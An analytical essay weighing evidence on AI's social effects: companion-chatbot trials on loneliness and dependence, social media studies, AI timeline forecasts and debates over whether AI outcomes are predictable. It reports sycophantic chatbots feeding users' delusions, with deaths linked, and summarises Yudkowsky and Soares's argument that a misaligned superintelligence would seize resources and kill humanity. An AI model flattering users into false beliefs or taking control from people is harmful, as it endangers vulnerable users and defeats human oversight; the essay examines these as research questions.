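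On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed older models, including GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes what followed. In one widely endorsed Reddit complaint, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that people's attachment to particular models "feels different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies, and called the sudden removal a mistake. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat. The company gave 15 days' notice when it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI (2026) wrote that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day by then.

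Platformer points out that much weaker models had inspired strong feelings for years, and that five days before the GPT-5 release about 200 people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Claude 3, a retired family of Anthropic models. Someone could have predicted that a few users would grieve, but it was harder to predict how many would and how strongly. Angry forum posts are not a good measure of either, even afterwards.

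### What trials have found about loneliness and dependence

Early experiments gave reasons for optimism. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) argued that companion chatbots relieve loneliness mainly by making people feel heard. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), reports that this relief appears both right after a conversation and over a week. The chatbots relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

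A later trial with students gave a different result. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only texting another student reduced loneliness more than journaling did. The chatbot reduced it by about 2 percent, the same as the journal, according to 404 Media. The lead author, Ruo-Ning Li, had expected the chatbot to help about as much as the other student. The paired students had briefly met face to face first, so the comparison was not perfectly even. A chatbot may also comfort people for an evening or a week without making a new student less lonely after two weeks.

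*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab that asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Its nine groups combined text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice with personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. By the end, participants were on average very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. No group went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes.

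The people who talked to ChatGPT for longest each day ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the researchers did not control how long people talked, and people who were becoming lonelier may have chosen to talk more. At average levels of use, people randomly assigned to text became more dependent than either voice group, although people often expect a warm, humanlike voice to draw users in more.

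Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion app, or to play word games without AI, for ten minutes a day over three weeks. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, but this is a correlation based on their own judgement.

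The trial with the most detail on dependence is reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute adjusted the internal workings of one open model to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The version's warmth made no discernible difference to their emotional or social health.

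In the first session, people rated the warm versions of the AI 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points. Over the same sessions, people became sadder at the end of conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. About 23 percent of all participants came to like the AI less while feeling sadder to leave it, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one. Sadness at the end of a chat is much milder than addiction, and four weeks is too short to show whether one leads to the other.

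Companies usually train models on people's preferences in single conversations, but Kirk and colleagues found that these preferences overestimate how much people will like a warm model later. A month with a warm version also made people more inclined to think that AI is truly conscious, by about 5 points out of 100, while a single conversation had no such effect.

### Newer evidence from 2026

Most of this research concerns people who use AI for company or emotional support, but Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. About 84 percent said they used AI mostly to be productive. Compared with the one-day group, the fourteen-day group became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time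 socialising. They were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI. Participants said that during the break they asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI.

The effect on loneliness was modest and barely statistically significant. Participants also knew they had given something up, which may have prompted them to go out more. If the finding holds, though, it is an example of an easily missed effect, because few researchers had looked for loneliness among people who use AI to write emails and look things up.

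*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented personalities, for about a year. People who remained heavily engaged with chatbots had slightly lower well-being at the end. They also spent less time with others in person, which accounted for most of the link. The study lasted much longer than the trials but was not an experiment. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. That survey measured chatbot use, social contact and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from others and turned to chatbots.

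The evidence therefore suggests that average effects over a few weeks are small. Whether they are helpful or harmful is less clear, and *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the link between AI companionship and well-being depends on who uses the systems and how.

### Rare harms and large numbers

A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to many people. Suppose that a chatbot with one billion users badly harms 0.1 percent of them:

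0.001 × 1,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 people

If chatbots harmed one user in 1,000, a trial the size of the OpenAI and MIT one, with 981 participants, would be expected to include about one such person and would have a 37 percent chance of including none (0.999^981). If the well-being of everyone harmed fell by three standard deviations, an enormous drop, the overall average would fall by 0.003 standard deviations, far less than the Oxford trial's margin of error of about 0.05. If 0.1 percent of people would develop the same problem without any chatbot, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have the customary 80 percent chance of detecting that chatbots double this rate.

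Delusional thinking may be a harm of this kind. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) cites almost 300 documented cases in which long conversations with a chatbot left people highly confident of outlandish beliefs, and at least 14 deaths linked to serious cases. It also presents a mathematical model in which a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear can mislead even a user who weighs evidence perfectly. The model makes this mechanism plausible but does not show how often it operates.

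*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines about 391,000 messages from 19 affected users. About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half had discussed whether the AI was sentient. Although 81 percent of the conversations involved GPT-4o, this figure does not show how dangerous it was relative to other models, because the study had no comparison group and GPT-4o was very widely used. In a test reported in *DelusionEval* (2026), current chatbots had to continue conversations taken from 18 such users, and they still behaved in ways typical of these spirals.

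None of these sources can establish how often chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 700,000 out of a billion. But that figure includes people who were unwell for any reason. Psychotic disorders begin in roughly 27 of every 100,000 people each year, according to a 2019 pooled estimate by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues, so about 270,000 of a billion users would fall ill in a typical year even if AI had no effect. Some of the documented cases probably would have occurred anyway, and chatbots may have caused or worsened others.

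In August 2023, well before journalists began to report such cases widely, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He identified the kind of harm correctly, but nobody then could say whether it would affect a few dozen people or a few million, and the plausible range is still wide.

### Social media after fifteen years

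Social media is the obvious test of whether long use of a technology settles such questions, since teenagers have used it heavily for about fifteen years. Over part of that time, their mental health got worse in several countries. In the United States, the share of high school girls who reported persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 percent in 2011 to 57 percent in 2021, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

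The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were a major cause of the rise in mental illness among adolescents. He points to the timing, to the larger rise among girls, who use social media more, and to the loss of sleep and of time with friends. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, replied in *Nature* that most studies find small or mixed associations, and that young people who are already struggling may use the platforms more. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health at the population level.

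Researchers disagree even about how strongly social media use correlates with poor mental health. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. In 2022 Jean Twenge, Haidt and colleagues reanalysed some of the same data and argued that grouping social media with television and computers had hidden a stronger link between social media and poor mental health among girls.

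Experiments can separate cause from correlation, and several have found small harms from social media. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid American adults to leave Facebook for four weeks, which raised their well-being by about 0.09 standard deviations. In a much larger experiment before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 people, six weeks without Facebook improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram improved it by 0.04. Luca Braghieri and colleagues compared American colleges that Facebook reached at different times between 2004 and 2006, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations.

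Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 social media experiments in 2024 and found an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch objected that he had mixed breaks of a day or so, when people may feel withdrawal, with longer breaks, which tend to help. The objection is reasonable, but sorting studies after seeing their results makes it easier to find a pattern.

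Most of these experiments also tested adults, who left a platform while their friends stayed on it. Such trials cannot measure what would happen if everyone left. Haidt's central claim is about groups. He argues that once nearly every teenager is on social media, one who quits alone loses touch with the rest. An experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues suggests that such group effects are real. American college students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while others kept using it, but on average they would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to give it up.

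Fifteen years of use have produced fairly good estimates of what happens when an adult stops using social media for a few weeks. They have not settled whether social media changed a generation, although several of the experiments make a small average harm more likely than none. The delay in answering that question was partly avoidable, because platforms spread without planned comparison groups and kept much of their data to themselves. Braghieri and colleagues could study Facebook's arrival only because it happened to reach colleges in stages. Learning by doing (finding out what a technology does by using it) works much better when someone arranges to measure the results.

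### Fixed products and changing societies

Researchers can forecast the short-term, average effect of a product that stays the same if they have first tested it on similar people. On present evidence, a month of brief daily conversations with a chatbot like those in the trials will barely change the average adult's loneliness and will leave some users more attached to the chatbot. Without a trial, even specialists' expectations are unreliable, as the student experiment showed.

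Chatbots change quickly. The OpenAI and MIT trial, published in March 2025, tested GPT-4o. OpenAI changed that model the following month and retired it from ChatGPT within a year. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that behaviour aimed at forming a relationship with the user rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. Results from an older model may still help predict the effects of a newer one, but nobody has shown how well.

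Effects on norms and relationships are even harder to forecast, because a trial changes only the participants' habits. The people who gave up ChatGPT for two weeks could turn to friends and colleagues who were still used to being asked for help. If most people take their questions to AI for a decade, those friends may become less willing to help, or they may have more time to enjoy each other's company. A two-week trial cannot show which would happen.

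The effects on children will take the longest to observe. A child born in 2026 will turn eighteen in 2044, and no experiment can show before then how growing up with AI affects adult friendships or marriages. Psychologists can list possibilities, such as teenagers confiding less in one another or shy children gaining confidence by practising conversation. But they have no track record that would justify assigning probabilities to these outcomes, so this is Knightian uncertainty at best, and the surprising result about people who use AI mostly for work suggests that the list is incomplete. Studies that start following children now would reduce the uncertainty each year, though each would describe the effects of models that younger children no longer use.

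## The case that the effects can be forecast after all

Some people think AI's effects can be forecast better than the argument from unpredictability implies, but their forecasts differ widely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, writing as computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect a superintelligent AI to kill everyone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic objects to treating the outcome as something to guess, because he thinks it depends on decisions people have yet to make.

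### Why AI's effects may come slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean that AI's effects will be small. They argue that a technology passes through four stages before it changes an economy, and that something limits the speed of each:

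1. Invention. Researchers develop new methods, such as large language models. They tend to crowd around popular ideas (for decades they neglected neural networks), and the cost of computing limits what they can try.
2. Products. Companies turn a method into something useful, which is slow where mistakes are costly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades, because developers could not safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to learn faster.
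3. Adoption. People learn when a product helps and when it lets them down, and they change their habits. A company can release an app to everyone in a day, but its users still learn at human speed.
4. Diffusion. Organisations rearrange their work, and laws and norms change. Electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired and trained workers.

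A breakthrough in AI methods directly speeds up only the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think economic change would be gradual even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor forecast the pace of AI's effects. In September 2025 they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that AI's social effects in three to five years are "anyone's guess". They cited the harm done by sycophantic chatbots, which surprised most observers, and the AI manipulation of elections, which many people had predicted but which had not materialised. They therefore accept much of the premise that AI's effects are unpredictable. They reject the conclusion that its development should be restrained because they expect effects to appear slowly enough for people to notice and respond, and they would rather spend effort on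 resilience.

That makes the forecast of pace crucial, and not everyone accepts it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out the opposing case that a highly capable AI might adapt itself to each organisation, solve its own deployment problems and learn on the job, while competition pushes firms to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI, in regulation and in institutions that are hard to reform, so a better AI does not remove them. Their reply is convincing for hospitals and courts, but less so for a new software firm that builds its work around AI from the start, or for an AI lab, which can use its own inventions immediately.

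The two sides also disagree about how fast people are adopting AI. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) says that 40 percent of American employees used AI at work, up from 20 percent in 2023, and that the internet took about five years to reach the adoption rates that AI reached in two. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such figures ignore how much people use AI, and that a personal computer cost far more to try than a chatbot. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan put generative AI's share of American working hours at only 0.5 to 3.5 percent. Even an accurate measure of use would not settle the main question, because firms may still be paying the costs of reorganising and see the gains only later.

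### What later AI progress has overtaken

Some of the observations that Narayanan and Kapoor used in 2025 are out of date. They cited the finding that fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose a "thinking" model (one that reasons at length before answering) on any given day. As they noted, GPT-5 raised this share sharply by switching users to such a model automatically. They also described a gap between what AI agents can do and what they can do reliably. METR measures reliable performance by the length of the longest tasks, in human working time, that AI completes at least 80 percent of the time. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most members of a forecasting panel expected this length to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI reached it in April.

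They were also too dismissive of AI's part in AI research. In 2025 they considered the field nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and thought AI's effect on real software engineering was probably modest. An estimate METR published in November 2026 suggests otherwise. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and concluded that the scores of the company's models on a combined set of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the extra speed.

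*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reports that these numbers are uncertain. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the test questions are give values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that faster growth in training compute could not explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence.

Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and the first research question they list for their new nonprofit is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still expect AI to change society only as fast as people and organisations adapt. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on open-ended tasks and on tasks with easily checked answers,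 where it has improved rapidly. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

The theory was meant to hold at any level of AI capability, so progress in capabilities does not refute it. Events outside the labs are a better test, and so far they have supported the theory. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years. The magazine Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction.

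Many people who agree that very capable AI is close still disagree about what happens next. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suggests making this disagreement concrete with a question. If AI in 2028 could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers who develop batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft, how many years of progress, at the old human pace, would those fields make in one calendar year? People who think experiments, factories and permits set the pace will give a lower number than people who think the main shortage is of good ideas.

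### History and social science as guides

A simpler kind of optimism relies on how earlier technologies turned out. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Schlott (2026) argues that history can guide people even in times that feel unprecedented, and that technology has made lives better.

This is hard to dispute over the long run. People in industrial countries live far longer than their ancestors did in 1800 and are much richer. But a forecast that holds over two centuries can fail for a generation. The economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only about 12 percent. A forecast in 1800 that machines would make life better would probably have been wrong for a hand weaver, though right for his great-grandchildren. Someone who accepts the whole historical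 argument could still want to slow AI down to spare people such a transition.

The economist Robin Hanson goes further. He thinks social scientists can say a great deal about even a radically changed society if they first assume a particular technology and then apply ordinary theory. In *The Age of Em* (2016) he assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run it as software that can do a person's work. Copying one of these software workers costs little more than the hardware to run it. Competition between copies therefore pushes wages down towards that cost, and ordinary people can no longer live on what they earn, although those who own capital become rich. The economy might double every month or so. The forecast is not reassuring, but Hanson derives it from supply and demand, without having to foresee the events along the way.

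He cites *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, in support of long-range forecasting. A later evaluation judged about 80 percent of its predictions about computers and communications accurate and timely, though its record in other fields was much worse. These predictions were mostly about which technologies people would have, so they are weak evidence that anyone can predict how a society will react to those technologies.

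Hanson's own forecast remains untested, because AI companies have built their systems without copying brains. His method also requires economists to agree, at least roughly, on what follows from a given technology, but in the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists disagreed mainly about this.

### An easy call about where AI leads

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish easy predictions about the future from hard ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though nobody can predict the path of each molecule. An amateur playing chess against a top program can be sure of losing without foreseeing its moves. They think the outcome of building superintelligence with present methods is similarly easy to predict, even though it is very hard to say when superintelligence will arrive or what will happen on the way.

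Their argument is roughly as follows. Developers do not design an AI's goals line by line. They train a system until it behaves well, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Its goals will therefore probably differ from the intended ones in ways nobody can predict. A superintelligence could achieve almost any goal more fully by taking control of the energy and materials that people need to live, and people could not stop it.

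Yudkowsky and Soares claim that nearly everything the AI might want would be fatal to humanity, though they do not claim to know what it would want. Similarly, someone who cannot name the winning lottery numbers can still be confident that a particular ticket will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop AI development because of this specific harm, so they do not need a general rule that people should hold back when effects are unknown.

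The chess comparison shows what an easy call requires. Under the usual rating formula, a player's expected score against an opponent rated *d* points higher is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))

An amateur rated 2,000 points below a chess program can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. This is easy to predict because people have played millions of games and know how ratings relate to results. Nobody has such ratings for humanity and a superintelligence, and the chess comparison also assumes that the two are opponents.

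The lottery comparison has a similar weakness. A ticket almost certainly loses because every combination has the same chance of being drawn. Developers push training hard towards systems that help people, so it is not a random draw from all possible goals. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training selects for behaviour and leaves the goals behind it largely open. Researchers disagree strongly about whether training gets close enough to the goals developers intend. A critic who doubts that training leaves goals so open can reasonably doubt that the forecast is an easy call.

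### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the hard call of giving a date, but the AI Futures Project gives dates and revises them in public. Its researchers also fear loss of control. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call for an urgent pause or substantial slowdown, ideally followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align an AI that can take over AI research.

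Their forecasts have moved a good deal since their first scenario, *AI 2027*:

| Published | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's founder, has a median of late 2029 for an "automated coder" |
| April 2026 | His median for the same milestone is mid-2028 |
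| August 2026 | The dates move slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | All the authors expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down |

An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is reached when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human team and no AI. Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of the group, had given even odds that this second milestone would come before 2029. The authors now also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

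AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the move in April as a response to new evidence. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that their dates had hardly changed and that better modelling had made them "somewhat more confident". Less than three months later came METR's report on Anthropic. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then the speed due to AI is:

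1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The project rounds this to 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4 percent.

A forecast that shifts this much on one report cannot have had very firm support beforehand, though good forecasters do change their minds when they learn something. The report itself relies on evidence from one company and a guess about AI's share of the gain. If the true acceleration were 1.1, the lowest of METR's alternative figures, the same calculation would give only 1.08. Lifland and colleagues checked their new date with several simpler methods, which mostly gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. Several of those methods also use recent data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears.

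These revisions matter for policy, though they do not count against an easy call about where AI leads, because that call does not depend on the date. Someone who expects a dangerous system in 2027 has reason to accept a crude and expensive pause now, while someone who expects it in 2035 could spend some years designing a better one.

### Effects as the result of choices

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk from AI depends heavily on what developers and governments do. He rejects the idea that building it is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice", with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, whether criminals can use a model to build a weapon depends on its safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, inspect it and hold it back when something looks wrong. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable,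 because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first, but he wants development to slow down enough for people to steer it.

This is partly right. A driver's chance of crashing depends on how they drive as well as on the road. But Amodei's examples are dangers that a developer can influence directly, while wages and friendships depend on how millions of people and firms respond to a product. Even the developer's own choices can go wrong. OpenAI chose every change in the sycophantic update to GPT-4o and was still surprised by the result.

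People's individual choices can also lead to a situation that most of them dislike. The students in the TikTok experiment would on average have paid to rid their whole college of the app. Although each of them chose to use it, no student could choose a campus without it. If AI changes how people work or make friends in a similar way, its effects are chosen only if some institution can choose for the group.

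Several economists treat the technology's effects on work as a matter of choice. Erik Brynjolfsson warns of a "Turing Trap", in which researchers aim to imitate people, firms use the result to replace them, and wealth and power become concentrated. He would prefer benchmarks that reward systems for doing with people what neither could do alone. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson also want technology to make workers more useful. Goldfarb's *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?* describes these economists as asking a whole research field to change its objectives, on the theory that this will lead the economy away from job losses and inequality.

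Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, doubts that anyone can sort technologies in this way. A tool that automates one person's rare and valuable skill may help everyone else do that work. Satellite navigation, for example, made a taxi driver's memory of the streets less valuable but let many more people drive for a living. Conversely, he notes that much of the first 50 years of computing seemed to extend human abilities but appears to have increased inequality. If he is right, a government that subsidises AI designed to assist workers may not get the distribution of income it wants.

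His objection applies more generally to the idea of choosing effects. To choose an effect, people must forecast which action will produce it, though this may be easier than forecasting what will happen overall. A car company can learn that seat belts save lives by comparing crashes with and without them, even if it can't predict how many people will crash next year. Developers can run similar trials on particular features of a chatbot, but not on its effects over a generation.

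Better methods might help with the rest. A September 2026 article in The Conversation, republished by EconoTimes as *Cyber attacks?* (2026), argues that people need to improve their anticipatory thinking to pace AI effectively. Common methods include writing several contrasting scenarios, or imagining that a project has failed and asking why. These exercises add outcomes to the list, though without reliable probabilities. This can turn ignorance into Knightian uncertainty and let people prepare for something they would otherwise have missed.

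Training can also improve forecasts of better-defined events. In a four-year geopolitical tournament, Welton Chang and colleagues found that about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning made people's forecasts 6 to 11 percent more accurate. Most of the questions concerned events within about a year, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts for 2040.

### Inventions or species?

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and ask how those cases turned out. This is difficult for AI because the answer depends almost entirely on which class they use.

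Suppose AI belongs with past inventions. The economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar list 24 technologies that transformed whole economies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. None has destroyed humanity. A simple rule due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance that something will happen on the next occasion if it has never happened in *n* earlier ones:

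1 ÷ (*n* + 2) = 1 ÷ 26 ≈ 3.8 percent

This shows that even a perfect record is too short to rule out a rare disaster. It does not estimate the danger from AI, because it assumes that AI resembles the other 24 technologies, which is the point in dispute. The record also had to be perfect, since a technology that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it.

AI could also be compared with cases in which a species met a more capable rival. When modern humans spread from Africa, Neanderthals and Denisovans lived in Europe and Asia, and both died out. Many of the largest animals in the Americas and Australia disappeared after people arrived. This comparison suggests a far higher risk, but it is easy to pick only the cases that fit, and other species, such as rats and crows, do well alongside people. These cases also differ from AI because none of the species built its rival, tested it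 and decided whether to release it.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the comparison with species. They deny that intelligence can be measured on a single scale and argue that what matters is power, which people have always increased by using tools. On this view, the rival to a powerful AI is a person equipped with AI. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that nobody has given a good reason why AI could not learn to do anything a person can, including manage other AIs. If it can, a person working with AI may add nothing, and experience with ordinary tools becomes a poor guide to AI's effects.

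That still would not make AI a species. Animals compete for food and territory because evolution favoured those that did, whereas an AI could be better than people at every job and have no interest in replacing them. The easy call also depends on whether training tends to produce such interests. Forecasters cannot settle that question by choosing a reference class, and their choice mostly reflects what they already believe about it.

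The choice of reference class matters less for milder effects, but even a suitable class may be uninformative about them. The obvious comparisons for AI's effect on teenagers are television, telephones and social media. Psychologists still disagree about what social media did to adolescents, even after fifteen years of heavy use.

### Whose forecasts have come true

In a comparison of forecasts with 18 months of progress, published in October 2026, Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts did better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as things they expected within six months tended to take six to 18. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems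 was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though nobody had formally validated the solution when he wrote. He had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have done comparatively well. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to about 75 percent. They graded their own work, but they had published specific numbers that anyone can check. Yudkowsky and Soares have no comparable record for their central claim, since nobody can score it until someone builds a superintelligence.

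Todd and other forecasters who expected little change in the economy by now were also right. This is only weak evidence for slow diffusion, because many people who expect rapid change later also expected little by 2026. Amodei's view that people choose the effects is harder to test, because even a disaster could be explained as the result of bad choices. His more specific warning about white-collar jobs has not come true so far.

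Kokotajlo's longest track record dates from August 2021, when he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI's future. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as reading like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the following years. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that its predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but in a podcast discussion with one of them, Kokotajlo conceded that his social predictions had mostly got even the direction wrong. He had expected, for example, that AI-driven propaganda and censorship would split the internet into rival ideological territories.

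## Whether uncertainty by itself counts for or against going ahead

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, agrees that nobody can foresee AI's long-run effects, and concludes that people should build it anyway. He made this argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), which he posted on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, in the same month as the pause letter.

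### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Cowen begins by noting that when printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had any real idea what they would bring. Printing made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible, but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have printing.

He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, by which he means treating every specific scenario, including human extinction, as a distant possibility. He suspects that people who argue about extinction at length talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is much easier to describe than how a society full of AI would function.

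One objection is that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. Cowen replies that staying on the ground is not an option. Most living Americans have known only physical safety and slow technological change, and he thinks this period is ending whatever anyone does about AI. In his view, AI at least offers large benefits along with the upheaval, including help with other threats to humanity. He adds that waiting could let China take the lead, and he sees no prospect of international agreement. He still supports work on alignment and has funded some.

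Much of Cowen's argument has little to do with uncertainty. He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, which is the kind of long-range forecast he says nobody is good at making.

### Alexander, Mowshowitz and Aschenbrenner reply

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to conclude something will be fine because nobody has any idea how it will go. He imagines astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Not knowing what it would do would not reassure anyone.

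Alexander tries to repair Cowen's argument and finds that none of the repairs work. One repair estimates the chance that the aliens will kill everyone by counting scenarios, but the result depends on how finely the possibilities are divided, and the scenarios need not be equally likely. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders short of uranium, and if killing everyone is only one of a hundred possibilities, this method gives it a 1 percent chance. Splitting "they want to study us" into ten kinds of study would lower that estimate without making the aliens any less dangerous.

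Another possible fix is to use a base rate from past inventions, but that leads back to the dispute over which reference class to use. Alexander also rejects the idea that an unproven danger has a probability of zero. He recalls that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors treated a lack of evidence that the virus spread between people as evidence that it did not.

His own rule, that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 percent, has a similar flaw to scenario counting. The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses an example in *Cluelessness* (2016). Someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and all you know is that each cover has a single colour. The rule gives a 50 percent chance that the book is red, and the same for blue and for green, which adds up to 150 percent when the total cannot exceed 100.

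Alexander does not use this rule for AI. He puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33 percent after thinking at length about how that might happen, so his worry is about a specific harm. Anyone who saw his starship would also know that its builders had technology far beyond ours, and that knowledge accounts for much of the alarm. Pure ignorance would justify neither calm nor alarm, and "nobody knows, so it will be a disaster" is as bad an inference as the one he attacks.

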